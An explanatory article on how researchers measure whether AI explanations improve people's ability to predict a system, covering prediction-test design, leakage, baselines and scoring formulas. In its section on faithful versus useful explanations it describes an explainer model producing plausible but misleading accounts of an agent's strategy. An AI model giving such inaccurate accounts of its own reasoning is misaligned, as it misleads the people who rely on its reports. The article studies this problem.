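# Measuring whether transparency helps people predict AI systems: mental model accuracy as an outcome metric

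## What is a mental model of an AI system, and why measure its accuracy?

A mental model of an AI system is the set of beliefs that a person uses to work out what the system will do, why, and where it will fail. For example, an email user may believe that the spam filter looks for words such as "prize", never blocks people in the address book, and learns to let similar messages through when a message is moved out of the junk folder. Even when such beliefs are wrong, they affect how often the user checks the junk folder, or whether the user phones a client whose invoice has not arrived. Mental model accuracy is how closely these beliefs match the system. Researchers usually score it by asking people to predict the system's behaviour and counting how often they are right.

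In 1983, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described in *Some Observations on Mental Models* how he had seen people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and other devices. He called whatever a person is learning or using the "target system", a term that fits an AI system equally well. He wrote the target system as *t*, the user's mental model of it as *M(t)*, and the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model as *C(M(t))*. Nobody can inspect *M(t)* directly, so every measurement of a mental model produces some version of *C(M(t))*. Norman held that researchers can get one only by observing users and running experiments with them.

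For his calculator study, Norman gave people arithmetic problems, asked them to think aloud as they worked, and questioned them afterwards. All of them had reasonable experience with their calculators. Whichever type they used, they pressed the clear key several times before each problem, although only the simplest type needed clearing between problems. One user pressed ENTER twice, called the habit a superstition, and said it felt more comfortable. Another refused to use the calculator's memory for fear of wiping it by mistake, and wrote her intermediate results on paper. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people forget details, confuse similar devices, and have little ability to "run" a model to see what a device would do next.

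He also thought the superstitions made sense. A single rule that works on every calculator saves people from remembering how each one works, and an extra key press takes almost no effort. In his account, mental models have to be functional but usually are not technically accurate. This complicates measuring them, because a person can hold a false belief for years without encountering a situation that tests it. For example, a user who thinks the spam filter never blocks a known contact will have no trouble until it blocks one.

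### Kinds of belief

A functional mental model covers how to use a system and what it does. A structural mental model also covers how the system works inside. *Tell me more?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) drew on this distinction in a study of a music recommender and called accuracy "soundness". A listener with a functional model might know that approving a song brings more songs like it. A listener with a structural model would also know whether the recommender judges similarity by tempo, artist or the tastes of other listeners. If the recommender starts to play the wrong music, the first listener can only keep disapproving of songs, while the second can guess which feature of an approved song caused the error. According to *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, functional models are good for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, but people find structural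 models hard to acquire from use alone. If so, people who need to deal with failures need another source of knowledge.

Beliefs also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, knowing which patterns hold in general. Knowing why a lender's system rejected a particular application is local. Someone can easily have local knowledge without global knowledge. For example, a user may know that a spam filter junked yesterday's invoice because it had an attachment, but not know what share of invoices the filter junks. Beliefs about a system's limits are global, and a supervisor who cannot check every output relies on them to decide which outputs to check.

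### Why transparency needs an outcome measure

A transparency intervention is any input given to people to help them understand a system better, such as an explanation of an output, a visualisation, an onboarding video or a page of documentation. If a company publishes forty pages on how its spam filter works, a regulator can confirm that the pages exist, but that doesn't show whether any reader now has more accurate beliefs about the filter.

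The easiest way to find out whether an explanation helped is to ask the people who read it, and much research has done that. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. In its questionnaire, people rate whether an explanation seems complete, has enough detail and is useful to their goals. These ratings describe the user, as do ratings of trust. High trust is good only if the system deserves it, which the rating alone can't show. The same group's later version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), adds that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, and that they sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems.

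In practice, how well people feel they understand an AI system does seem to differ from how well they actually understand it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It found that explanations raised subjective understanding, measured with ratings and questionnaires, but had mixed effects on objective understanding, measured with tasks such as prediction. Part of this contrast may come from differences between the systems and tasks, because the survey lists 22 papers that measured subjective understanding, 25 that measured objective understanding and only nine that measured both. The pattern is still reason enough not to substitute ratings for tasks. The survey also cites an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods involve human subjects.

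A measure of accuracy compares a user's belief about a system with what the system does, whether or not the system is right. For example, a user predicts what a spam filter will do with a message, the filter processes the message, and the prediction either matches the result or does not. A user who correctly expects the filter to junk a genuine invoice has an accurate belief, even though the filter is wrong.

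Not every system calls for this kind of knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting as a case where nobody needs an explanation, because either errors have no serious consequences or long experience has shown that the system works. They argue that the need arises when people have not fully specified the problem. For a complex task, engineers cannot list and test every situation in which a system may fail, so someone has to anticipate the failures that no test covered.

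### How prediction became the measure

Norman named predictive power as one of the properties a mental model needs, since its purpose is to let a person understand and anticipate a system. Machine learning researchers came to prediction by asking what makes a model interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and he set out several possible meanings. One was simulatability, which in its strictest sense means that a person can contemplate the whole model at once. More concretely, the person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.

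A decision tree of ten yes-or-no questions passes this test. Lipton argued, however, that decision trees and linear models don't pass it automatically, since a linear model with enough inputs is harder to work through than a compact neural network. He also noted that size is ambiguous, because a tree may have far too many branches to hold in mind even though each input takes a short path through it. A person could then simulate each decision without grasping the whole tree. Lipton's sense of simulatability is still in use. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

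Simulatability of this kind is a property of the model, and a researcher can claim it without testing anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected to how much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation has people, often lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Prediction belongs to the middle level, where they described two versions of it:

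- In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input, and says what the system will output.
- In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an explanation, an input and the system's output, and says what would have to change in the input to produce a different, desired output.

The meaning of counterfactual simulation has since shifted. With a spam filter, the original task would be to say what to alter in a blocked message so that it gets through. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), instead showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the system's output on it. For the spam filter, the experimenter would remove the message's attachment and ask whether the filter will still block it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps the original meaning, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the newer one,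 in which people predict the output on an edited input after seeing the output on the original.

The meaning of simulatability changed along with the tasks. In this line of research, it is how well a predictor can say what the target system will output. The predictor is a person or, in some recent studies, a language model standing in for one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term for the degree to which explanations help with such predictions. The predictor no longer has to hold the model in mind, so the measure works for systems of any size. However, a correct answer does not show how the predictor reached it. A spam filter mostly agrees with its users about what spam is, so a user who knows nothing about the filter can predict it fairly well by judging whether each email is spam. Experimenters have to design their tests to rule this out.

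Over the same years DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, made mental models part of an official evaluation scheme. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency sought systems that users could understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage. It acknowledged that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was itself a research problem. It ranked the capabilities it wanted by difficulty, from explaining single decisions, to conveying a model's overall strengths and weaknesses, to letting users find and correct mistakes.

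In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha set out an evaluation scheme with separate measures for user satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust. The mental model measure covered how well users understood individual decisions and the overall model, assessed strengths and weaknesses, and predicted what the system would do and how they could intervene. The scheme also specified that users should be able to predict behaviour in new situations, which they could not do just by memorising past outputs. The experiments compared four conditions: the explainable system with its explanations, without them, and with only part of them, and a control condition using a leading system that offered no explanations. Comparing the explainable system with and without its explanations isolates what they contribute, because the underlying system stays the same.

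By 2021 the programme's user studies had included about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by its manager, Turek. Hoffman and colleagues, who worked on the programme's psychology of explanation, recommended prediction tasks as a quick way to learn about a person's mental model. They wanted people to rate their confidence in each prediction and give their reasons for it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) also paired prediction with interviews.

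### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation can help someone predict a system and still misdescribe it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what drove the system's output. Lipton describes a game-playing agent whose builders trained a second model to explain the agent's strategy in words. The second model learned to reproduce explanations given by human players, so its explanations could sound plausible whether or not they described the agent's decisions. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

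An explanation's usefulness to a reader is how much it improves the reader's predictions, which is separate from its faithfulness. Suppose a spam filter reacts to the formatting of bulk mail, but its help page says it blocks advertisements. Most bulk mail is advertising, so people who have read the page will usually predict the filter well. They will be wrong about a club newsletter, which the filter blocks, and a plainly formatted advertisement, which it lets through. A full printout of the filter's parameters would be entirely faithful, but few readers could predict anything from it.

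The results of prediction tests therefore depend on both qualities, as *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* points out with some caveats. If people predict badly, the explanation may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful but too hard to use. An explanation that is wrong in the way the help page is can still let people predict well on ordinary inputs. Edited inputs are more likely to reveal that error, because an experimenter can keep the advertisement and change only its formatting.

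### The assumed chain

Research on transparency commonly assumes that transparency interventions make people's mental models more accurate, and that more accurate mental models lead to better decisions about when to accept, question or override a system. Gunning and Aha's diagram of the explanation process shows this chain of effects. Hoffman and colleagues explicitly called the chain a hypothesis and wrote that researchers should not take the connection between performance and understanding for granted. They cited 1984 work by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. In *Measures for explainable AI*, they also called their own diagram of the chain deficient as a psychological model.

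There is some early evidence that better mental models lead to better outcomes. In the music recommender study, *Tell me more?*, the participants whose mental models improved most also got better results from the recommender. Those participants may simply have been more attentive or more interested, which would account for both. The DARPA programme's results were more conditional. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the mental effort of interpreting them could get in the way. A prediction test can show whether transparency improves people's mental models, but testing whether better models improve their decisions requires an experiment that also records those decisions.

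## How is a prediction test built so that it measures understanding?

A correct prediction is evidence of an accurate mental model only if the participant had no easier way to reach it. When predicting a spam filter's verdict, for example, a participant might simply judge whether the message is spam, or copy the verdict from an explanation that includes it. Hase and Bansal tried to rule out several such shortcuts at once in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and later researchers have reused much of their procedure.

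Their participants predicted the outputs of two classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other labelled people in census records by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. A screening test checked that participants understood the procedure, the type of explanation they would see and how the experimenters had chosen the items.

### Forward simulation, step by step

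The forward test had four phases:

1. In the first learning phase, participants studied 16 examples. For each one they saw the input, the correct label and the classifier's output, but no explanation.
2. In the first prediction phase, they put the examples away and predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. In the second learning phase, they went back to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
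4. In the second prediction phase, they predicted the outputs on the same new inputs as before, again without the examples or explanations in front of them.

One sentence in the study's materials describes a film as "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys doing what they do best". The correct label is positive, but the classifier labelled it negative. As a forward item, the sentence would appear by itself, and the participant would predict the classifier's label. A participant who goes by the reviewer's meaning will answer "positive" and be wrong, while one who has learned from the explained examples that words like "cynical" count against a review is more likely to answer correctly.

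### Counterfactual simulation, step by step

The counterfactual test had two prediction rounds and no separate learning phase. In both rounds, participants saw an input, its correct label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the classifier's output on the edited version. The second round repeated the same items and added an explanation of the original output. Participants were never shown the classifier's actual output on the edited version.

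For example, the classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Some participants then saw an explanation from LIME. This method fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input and gives each important word a weight. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. The edit kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so a reader could work out that the output would stay positive, which it did. Five of six responses from participants who saw LIME or one of the other explanation types were right, up from three of six in the first round.

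The forward test measures something close to global understanding, because people have to draw general lessons from 16 explained examples and apply them to unfamiliar inputs. The counterfactual test is closer to a measure of local understanding, since people apply the explanation of one output to a similar input. An explanation method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Answers that leak from the explanation

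Leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the answer to a test item without conveying how the system works. The forward task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed allows this because participants see an explanation alongside the input whose output they must predict. For example, LIME's display for the sentence about teenage boys ended in a total score of 0.41. A participant who knows that a score below 0.5 means "negative" can answer from that number without reading the review. Hase and Bansal listed three earlier studies that tested participants on the same items they had explained.

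The remedy is to explain some inputs and test people on others. In the forward test, the explained examples never appear as test items. In the counterfactual test, people see an explanation of the original input and answer a question about the edited one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, made the same objection to earlier tests of the explanations that language models write. They added that reading an explanation for every input is tedious, so a good explanation should also help people with other inputs.

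Some recent tests are still open to leakage. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model predicts the target system's outputs on unseen test items and is given explanations of those same items. The explanations highlight parts of the input without stating the output, but the output is easy to guess if the highlighted words are "awful" and "boring". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that in one automated test, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class outscored every real explanation method.

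The forward test demands more of people's memory because it keeps explained and tested items apart. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned once the examples were gone. If explanations don't improve predictions in a forward test, they may have been uninformative, or participants may have understood them and then forgotten them.

An AI agent acting as the predictor may be able to run the edited input through the target system and read off the result instead of predicting it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) prevented this by letting their predictor agents read the target model's internal activity but not change its inputs or internals.

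### Guessing the correct label

The review classifier was right about 81% of the time and the income classifier about 83%. With randomly drawn test items, a participant who always gave the correct label would have predicted the classifier's output about that often without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so the classifier was wrong on half the items and always giving the correct label scored only 50%. In the counterfactual test, participants could instead repeat the classifier's original output, so the researchers chose edits that changed the output half the time.

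Balancing makes the test unlike ordinary use. The classifier was wrong on half the items instead of about a fifth, and participants knew this. Their scores therefore don't show how often they would predict the classifier correctly in everyday work, and they may have looked for errors they wouldn't otherwise have expected.

A test can also use a task on which people have no opinion of their own. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, used a classifier that told apart two similar Japanese characters in cursive handwriting. They recruited participants in English-speaking countries and described the characters as "moon" and "sun" symbols, so that few would connect them with Japanese. Their 12 test images included three each of the classifier's true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Using an unfamiliar task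 isolates what people learn from the explanations, but it doesn't test whether they can set aside their own judgement of a case to predict the system's, as doctors or loan officers would have to.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used one language model as the predictor and another as the target system. For one set of tests, they kept only edited questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer. If the predictor assumes the target system will answer as it would, it will be wrong on these questions. To do better, it has to use the target system's written reasoning.

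Researchers can also tell people to set their own opinions aside. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told 28 participants to guess a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no questions, even if they thought the robot was wrong. The researchers gave "I think the correct answer is yes" as an example of a poor reason for a guess. This instruction makes the task clear, but a participant who ignores it will still score well if the robot is usually right.

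### Practice and the baseline

Hase and Bansal's participants predicted the review classifier's outputs with 62.7% accuracy and the income classifier's with 70.7% before they saw any explanations. Both figures exceed the 50% that the simple shortcuts would give, presumably because participants had learned something from the examples and outputs they saw without explanations. If the experimenters had tested people only with explanations, they might have credited the explanations with all of this knowledge. They instead measured how accuracy changed from the round before explanations to the round after, which no earlier study had done with the same examples in both.

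Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. However, the explanations always came in the second round, when participants had already studied the same 16 examples and answered the same test items once. They may have done better because of this practice or worse because they were tired. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so the study can't separate these effects from that of the explanations. Practice alone probably didn't help much, because several methods showed changes close to zero, but tiredness or confusing explanations could also have cancelled out a benefit from practice.

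The usual solution is a separate control group that takes the prediction test twice without explanations. Reversing the order for half the participants would not work, because people can't forget an explanation they have already seen. Using a separate group requires more participants, because people differ in how well they predict and the groups have to be large enough for those differences to average out. The control group can also receive a dummy explanation, such as a heatmap with no information about the classifier, so that both groups have something extra to look at.

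Yeung and colleagues tested participants on the same 12 images in a baseline round and then in five rounds with explanations. They never revealed the answers, so participants could not memorise them. Scores rose after the baseline in every group, but this is hard to interpret because the baseline round showed only one example image of each character, and the later rounds gave people more material as well as more practice. The comparison between groups is more informative. Over the same number of rounds, some participants received explanations that targeted their weakest category of items, while others received randomly selected ones. With two of the three sets of explanations, people with targeted explanations averaged higher scores, although the results varied a lot.

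Researchers also have to decide what the predictor sees in the baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that language models gave of their own answers. In their standard baseline, the predictor saw the target model's answer to the original question. They also tried a baseline without that answer. Under this second baseline, the gain in prediction accuracy from explanations was largest for the smallest model in the Qwen 3 family, whose explanations had done poorly under the first. That model gave almost the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer made the others much easier to predict. The gain measured against the second baseline therefore included the benefit of seeing that answer, as well as any benefit from the explanation.

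### Items that predictors skip

Hase and Bansal required participants to make a prediction on every item, because people who can skip items may score well even when an explanation covers few cases. An earlier test of Anchor, one of the explanation methods they studied, did not require this. Suppose an explanation of a spam filter covers only messages from one company, which make up 10 of 100 test messages. Participants who answer only when they feel sure may answer those 10, get them all right and score 100%. If they have to answer every item and guess the other 90 with 50% accuracy, they will score 55%.

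When participants have to answer every question, their answers mix knowledge with guesses. Hong and Roth offered no "don't know" option, but asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and write down how they had made each prediction. Participants who had no idea were to pick an answer, choose the lowest rating and say that they had guessed.

In the same study, language models acting as predictors could decline to answer, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. In one condition, explanations raised overall accuracy from 36% to 66%. Most of that gain came from the predictor answering more often. It answered 77% of the items instead of 44%, while its accuracy on the items it answered rose only from 81% to 85%.

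Chen and colleagues excluded new questions from the accuracy score if annotators judged that the explanation implied no answer to them. For one set of general-knowledge questions, about 59% of the questions that language models had written for the test remained. Chen and colleagues reported separately how varied the remaining questions were, since an explanation can be accurate but cover only a very narrow range of cases.

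### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. All had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved quantities such as conditional probabilities. Ten took part again with a different dataset and explanation method. In total, the study collected 2,166 responses, of which 1,103 came from forward tests and 1,063 from counterfactual tests. It compared LIME with four other methods:

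- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the output is very likely to stay the same.
- The decision boundary method shows a short series of edits that leads to the opposite output.
- The prototype method shows the known example that the system treats as most similar to the input, along with the features that mattered most to the match.
- The composite method combines the other four.

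The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The first two result columns split the responses by data type, and the last two split the same responses by test type.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
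| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two effects were clear. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 points, and the prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. Hase and Bansal suggested that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input, which would explain why the prototypes did not help in forward tests. The prototype method is itself a classifier that explains its own decisions, so its result may partly reflect a difference between the classifiers.

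The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, about four tests each, so the confidence intervals are wide. LIME's true effect on census records could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. The composite method's effect on film reviews could be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15, so the study does not show that it was useless. Only two of the twenty estimates showed a clear effect, and about one would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. The study is better evidence that large, general benefits are unlikely than that LIME and prototypes work.

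Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had given its output. LIME and the composite method received the highest ratings, although the composite method had no clear effect on accuracy in any column. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted better on counterfactual items whose explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was similar. They found no evidence that ratings predicted usefulness, but noted that they had not shown the two were unrelated.

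### Choosing the edited inputs

A counterfactual test also depends on which edits the experimenters choose. Hase and Bansal used an algorithm that changed one to three features of census records to random new values. For reviews, it replaced a few words with words that tend to appear in similar contexts, which turned "simple in form but rich with human events" into "simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal acknowledged that nobody would write such a review, but argued that a classifier produces an output for any input and that they wanted to cover all of its behaviour. Such items are a weaker test of whether someone who will only see real reviews has a good enough mental model.

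When a test changes a single feature, any change in the output must come from that feature. Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which Gemma, a language model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An explanation that attributes the mistake to the parameter names predicts this result, whereas one that attributes it to poor arithmetic does not.

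Mayne and colleagues object that single-feature edits miss decisions that depend on combinations of features, and that they can produce impossible cases when features are related. When they applied one such method to personnel and medical records, it produced an executive with an entry-level salary and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A predictor who accurately understands how a system handles real records may reasonably be unsure what it will do with one like these.

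Language models can write more natural variations. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write new questions that a reader should be able to answer from an explanation. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. These questions are good at exposing false implications, but they are less likely to cover behaviour that the explanation leaves out, because they are written from it.

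Prediction questions can also test the predictor's knowledge of the world. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the predictor needs to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. A wrong prediction could come from a misleading explanation or from a difference between the predictor's general knowledge and the model's. Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow the explanation where it was relevant and otherwise use ordinary human knowledge, because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long. This made the judgements more consistent but did not remove the confound.

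World knowledge can make explanations look better as well as worse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested predictions on another real question about the same reading passage. A Llama model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer questions about it, rather than information about Llama. Swapping in another model's explanation is a useful control for this effect.

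The type of edit also determines how much room there is for explanations to improve predictions. Hong and Roth varied the same 50 questions in seven ways. Without explanations, participants predicted the target model's answers with 82% accuracy when the edit changed only a word, such as "all" to "some". When the new question assumed a changed fact, such as free CT scans for everyone, accuracy fell to 36%. On the easy variations, many people assumed the answer would stay the same, and an explanation could add little. On some of the hard ones, the explanation did not mention the condition that had changed.

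For most of their datasets, Mayne and colleagues looked for similar cases in existing data instead of writing new inputs. For a patient in a heart disease dataset, they found other patients who differed in at most two recorded features, and they kept a mix of people with and without the disease. Such cases are realistic and can differ in more than one way. The method works best for tabular data, where differences are easy to count, and the results depend on how similar the cases have to be. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to three and then five differences, the benefit of explanations shrank.

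Language models can produce different outputs from the same input, so Karvonen and colleagues sampled responses repeatedly before and after each edit. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. The edits without an effect had seemed promising enough to test, so a predictor could not dismiss them as implausible. The researchers also removed edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. These filters make the test fairer but limit it to behaviour with an identifiable cause. The main results were similar without them.

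Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers, where a prediction is clearly right or wrong. This format does not work when the target system writes free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a news summary should include the key event. Given an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics, a reader can predict that the summary will mention the ceremony, but not its exact words. Chen and colleagues suggested showing people the real output among several fakes and asking them to pick it out. The fakes would have to differ from the real output in the way the explanation describes. Otherwise, even a reader who understood the explanation could not tell them apart.

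## How are predictions turned into a score?

The simplest score is raw accuracy, the share of test items on which the prediction matches the target system's output. If someone predicts a spam filter's verdict on 100 messages and gets 79 right, their accuracy is 79%. Researchers usually compare two accuracies to isolate what explanations contribute.

### Gain

Let *A*₀ be the accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ the accuracy with them. Simulatability gain is the difference:

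gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

The gain is positive if the explanations improved predictions and negative if they misled people. The percentage-point changes in *Evaluating Explainable AI* were gains of this kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also uses the plain difference, but its predictors are language models, so the researchers could train one with explanations and another without. Neither predictor takes the test twice, which removes the effect of practice.

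Gain is an average, so improvements and losses offset each other. A gain of 2 points on 100 items could mean that two predictions improved and none got worse, or that 20 improved and 18 got worse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* counts the two kinds of change separately. In one example, the predictor had to predict a target model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that the model would answer 1890. After reading the model's reasoning, which included the mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. On another question, reading the model's reasoning led the predictor to abandon a correct prediction and wrongly expect the model to decline.

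### Adjusting for the baseline

How much explanations can improve predictions depends on how accurate the predictions were without them. People who already predict a system with 90% accuracy can gain at most 10 percentage points. In Hong and Roth's tests with language models as predictors, explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger predictor's by about 15, because the stronger one had less room to improve.

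Mayne and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The denominator is the error rate without explanations, so the score is the share of errors that the explanations removed. It is 1 if predictions become perfect, 0 if their accuracy doesn't change, and negative if they get worse.

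Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a ratio instead. Their participants learned to predict an image classifier over three sessions, each with five example images and a test on seven new ones. Some participants saw explanations with the examples, and a separate baseline group did not. If *K* is the number of examples seen so far, then:

Utility-*K* = *A*₁(*K*) / *A*₀(*K*)

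A Utility-*K* of 1 means that explanations made no difference. To get the Utility score, Colin and colleagues plotted Utility-*K* against *K* and took the area under the curve, which here is about the same as averaging the three sessions. For example, one classifier told huskies from wolves, and one group saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. This group's accuracy was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three sessions, while the baseline group's was 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average is 1.34, which matches the reported Utility score.

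The three formulas can rank the same results differently. Suppose researchers test two explanation methods on different sets of items:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain | Normalized gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70% | 79% | 9 points | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Method B | 90% | 93% | 3 points | 0.30 | 1.03 |

Method A removes 9 of 30 errors and method B removes 3 of 10, so they tie on normalized gain. Method A does better on the other two scores. The gain is probably the most useful score for someone who has to rely on these predictions, because it is the number of mistakes avoided per 100 items. Normalized gain is better for comparing explanations across tests of unequal difficulty.

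The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations from the language model Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.7%, and explanations from Gemini 3 Flash raised it from 74.6% to 82.4%. Pro had the larger gain (8.1 points against 7.8), but Flash had the larger normalized gain (0.31 against 0.28). The margins of error overlap on both scores, so neither ranking is reliable.

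For a fixed gain, a higher baseline raises the normalized gain and lowers the ratio. An improvement from 55% to 60% has a normalized gain of 0.11 and a ratio of 1.09, while an improvement from 90% to 95% has a normalized gain of 0.50 and a ratio of 1.06.

None of these scores corrects for guessing. The husky classifier had two possible outputs, so random guessing would be right half the time. After the first session, the baseline group was 5.7 percentage points above that level and the Grad-CAM group was 27.6 points above it. The Grad-CAM group was therefore almost five times as far above chance, although the ratio of the raw scores was only 1.39.

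### Noise and upper limits

Normalized gain is noisy when the baseline is high, because a small change in accuracy is then a large share of the room for improvement. Suppose each accuracy in the table comes from 100 items, and people with explanations get two fewer items right than the table shows. Method A's accuracy falls from 79% to 77%, and its normalized gain from 0.30 to 0.23. Method B's accuracy falls from 93% to 91%, but its normalized gain falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

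At high accuracies, the room for improvement shrinks faster than the chance variation in scores. On a test of 100 items, the standard deviation is about 4.6 points for a true accuracy of 70%, which is 15% of the 30 points available above it. For a true accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation is about 3 points, which is 30% of the 10 points available.

In Hong and Roth's results for human participants, explanations raised accuracy from 82% to 84% on the questions with one changed word, and from 36% to 40% on those that assumed a changed fact. The raw gain was larger on the changed-fact questions, but the normalized gain was larger on the changed-word questions, at 0.11 against 0.06. With 100 questions of each type, both comparisons depend on only a few answers. Mayne and colleagues warn that the score's variance grows as the denominator shrinks, and they used 7,000 pairs of original and related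 questions.

A normalized gain of 1 can also be out of reach, because nobody can perfectly predict a system that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knows a model's most likely answer. This limit was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations produced almost the same measured scores, 0.36 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma, but these were 46% and 38% of their respective limits.

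Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing both accuracies and the number of items. A reader can calculate all three scores from the accuracies, but cannot recover the accuracies from any one score.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues gave each explanation by a language model two scores, both based only on the "simulatable" questions, those to which the explanation implied an answer. Let *S* be the set of these questions. Then:

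precision = (questions in *S* where the implied answer matches the model's actual answer) / (all questions in *S*)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two different questions in *S*)

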